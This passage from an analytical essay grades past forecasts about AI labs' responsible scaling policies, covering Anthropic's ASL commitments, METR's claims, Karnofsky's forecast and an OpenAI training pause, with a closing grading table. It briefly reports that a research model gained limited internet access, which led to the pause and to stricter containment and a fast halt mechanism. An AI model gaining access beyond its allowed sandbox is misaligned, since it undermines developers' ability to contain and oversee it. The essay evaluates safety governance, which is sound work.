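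One reader asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand, searched, and found nothing in writing. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had clearly made predictions of this kind in front of more than 30 people at a conference in 2024. The reader pointed out that nobody had the exact wording or a probability, and that people's memories of a two-year-old conversation will differ. Several consistent witnesses would be real evidence that Yudkowsky expected this, but they couldn't supply a Brier score or tell us how many of his other predictions that day were wrong. Habryka left a better record himself, because he and Hubinger had set up a public prediction market on whether the policy would ever make Anthropic pause.

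The withdrawal alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company would probably drop a target that was impossible, that put it at a disadvantage, or that it had never meant to take seriously. The ASL-3 episode is more informative. It shows that Anthropic would accept considerable expense and inconvenience for a goal it could reach, which counts against pure insincerity. The best explanation is that the policy's design was foreseeably going to become too expensive, and politics made the problem worse. A better test of Anthropic's will would be a case in which it was clearly ahead and a delay would lose it most of its lead.

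### OpenAI's pause

In his review, Karnofsky did not expect such a policy to make any frontier company stop or slow its work on its own "by a significant amount". That forecast is already worth checking.

Seven months later, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, that a research model had gained limited internet access. In August, OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios.

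The September pause disproves the simpler claim that no leading company will ever stop on its own, but Karnofsky's forecast was narrower. He didn't say how long a "significant" pause would have to be, but he was discussing pauses that might last years, and this one lasted 11 days. It also followed an accident, whereas an RSP mainly requires a pause when a model's abilities outgrow the safeguards. To judge the forecast wrong, a grader would need evidence that OpenAI stopped because its written safety framework required it to, and would have to count 11 days as significant. Minutes of the decision could show why OpenAI stopped. Without them, the forecast stands, though it looks less certain than it did in February.

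The episode is more useful as evidence about design. OpenAI resumed after tightening its containment. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is very close to the "response" METR described in 2023, in which a developer stops until its protections have improved. The trigger was an event nobody could dispute, and the repair took days. ASL-4 had neither advantage, since its trigger was a disputed judgement and the repair might have taken years.

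It also weakens the argument that a company can't stop alone without falling behind. OpenAI was still one of the leading developers two months later. A year-long pause would be a much harder test, because rivals would have far more time to take advantage of it.

### The completed grades

The table grades the main claims as of early December 2026. The last column is a rough estimate of the chance that a second careful grader would reach the same overall verdict.

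| Claim | Fairest reading | Trigger met? | Followed? | Influence | Assumption or luck? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: defend ASL-3 models against misuse | Act once the company can't show that the risk is low | Yes, in May 2025 | Yes, for the uses the safeguards cover | The policy probably made the defences stronger | Sound assumption: the target was achievable | 80% |
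| Anthropic, 2023: protect ASL-3 models from theft | Stop most criminals, but not states or skilled insiders | Yes, in May 2025 | Probably, but critics dispute the scope | More security work, perhaps on the wrong priorities | Neither: the wording was unclear | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | A real promise, which Anthropic could revise openly | No, by Anthropic's own judgement | Untested; Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 | Put pressure on staff who assessed risks | Wrong assumption, and a foreseeable one | 70% |
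| METR, 2023: tests will show when to halt | Tests will convince outsiders as well as the developer | Partly: Anthropic couldn't rule out danger, or prove it | Anthropic added safeguards and did not halt | More testing and more published analysis | Wrong assumption, which METR had flagged | 80% |
| METR, 2023: the escape clause | Continue only after trying everything else and admitting the danger | No | Nobody is known to have used it | Little that outsiders can see | Bad hedge: it needed the same clear evidence | 70% |
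| METR, 2023: RSPs will help governments regulate | Laws will borrow from company practice | Not conditional | Partly, in California, New York and the EU | Large on the form of the laws, small on required safeguards | Some bad luck, with too little hedging | 65% |
| Karnofsky, 2026: no frontier company will pause significantly under such a policy | No pause of months that a written policy brings about | Not conditional | No clear exception so far | None known | Too early to judge | 75% |
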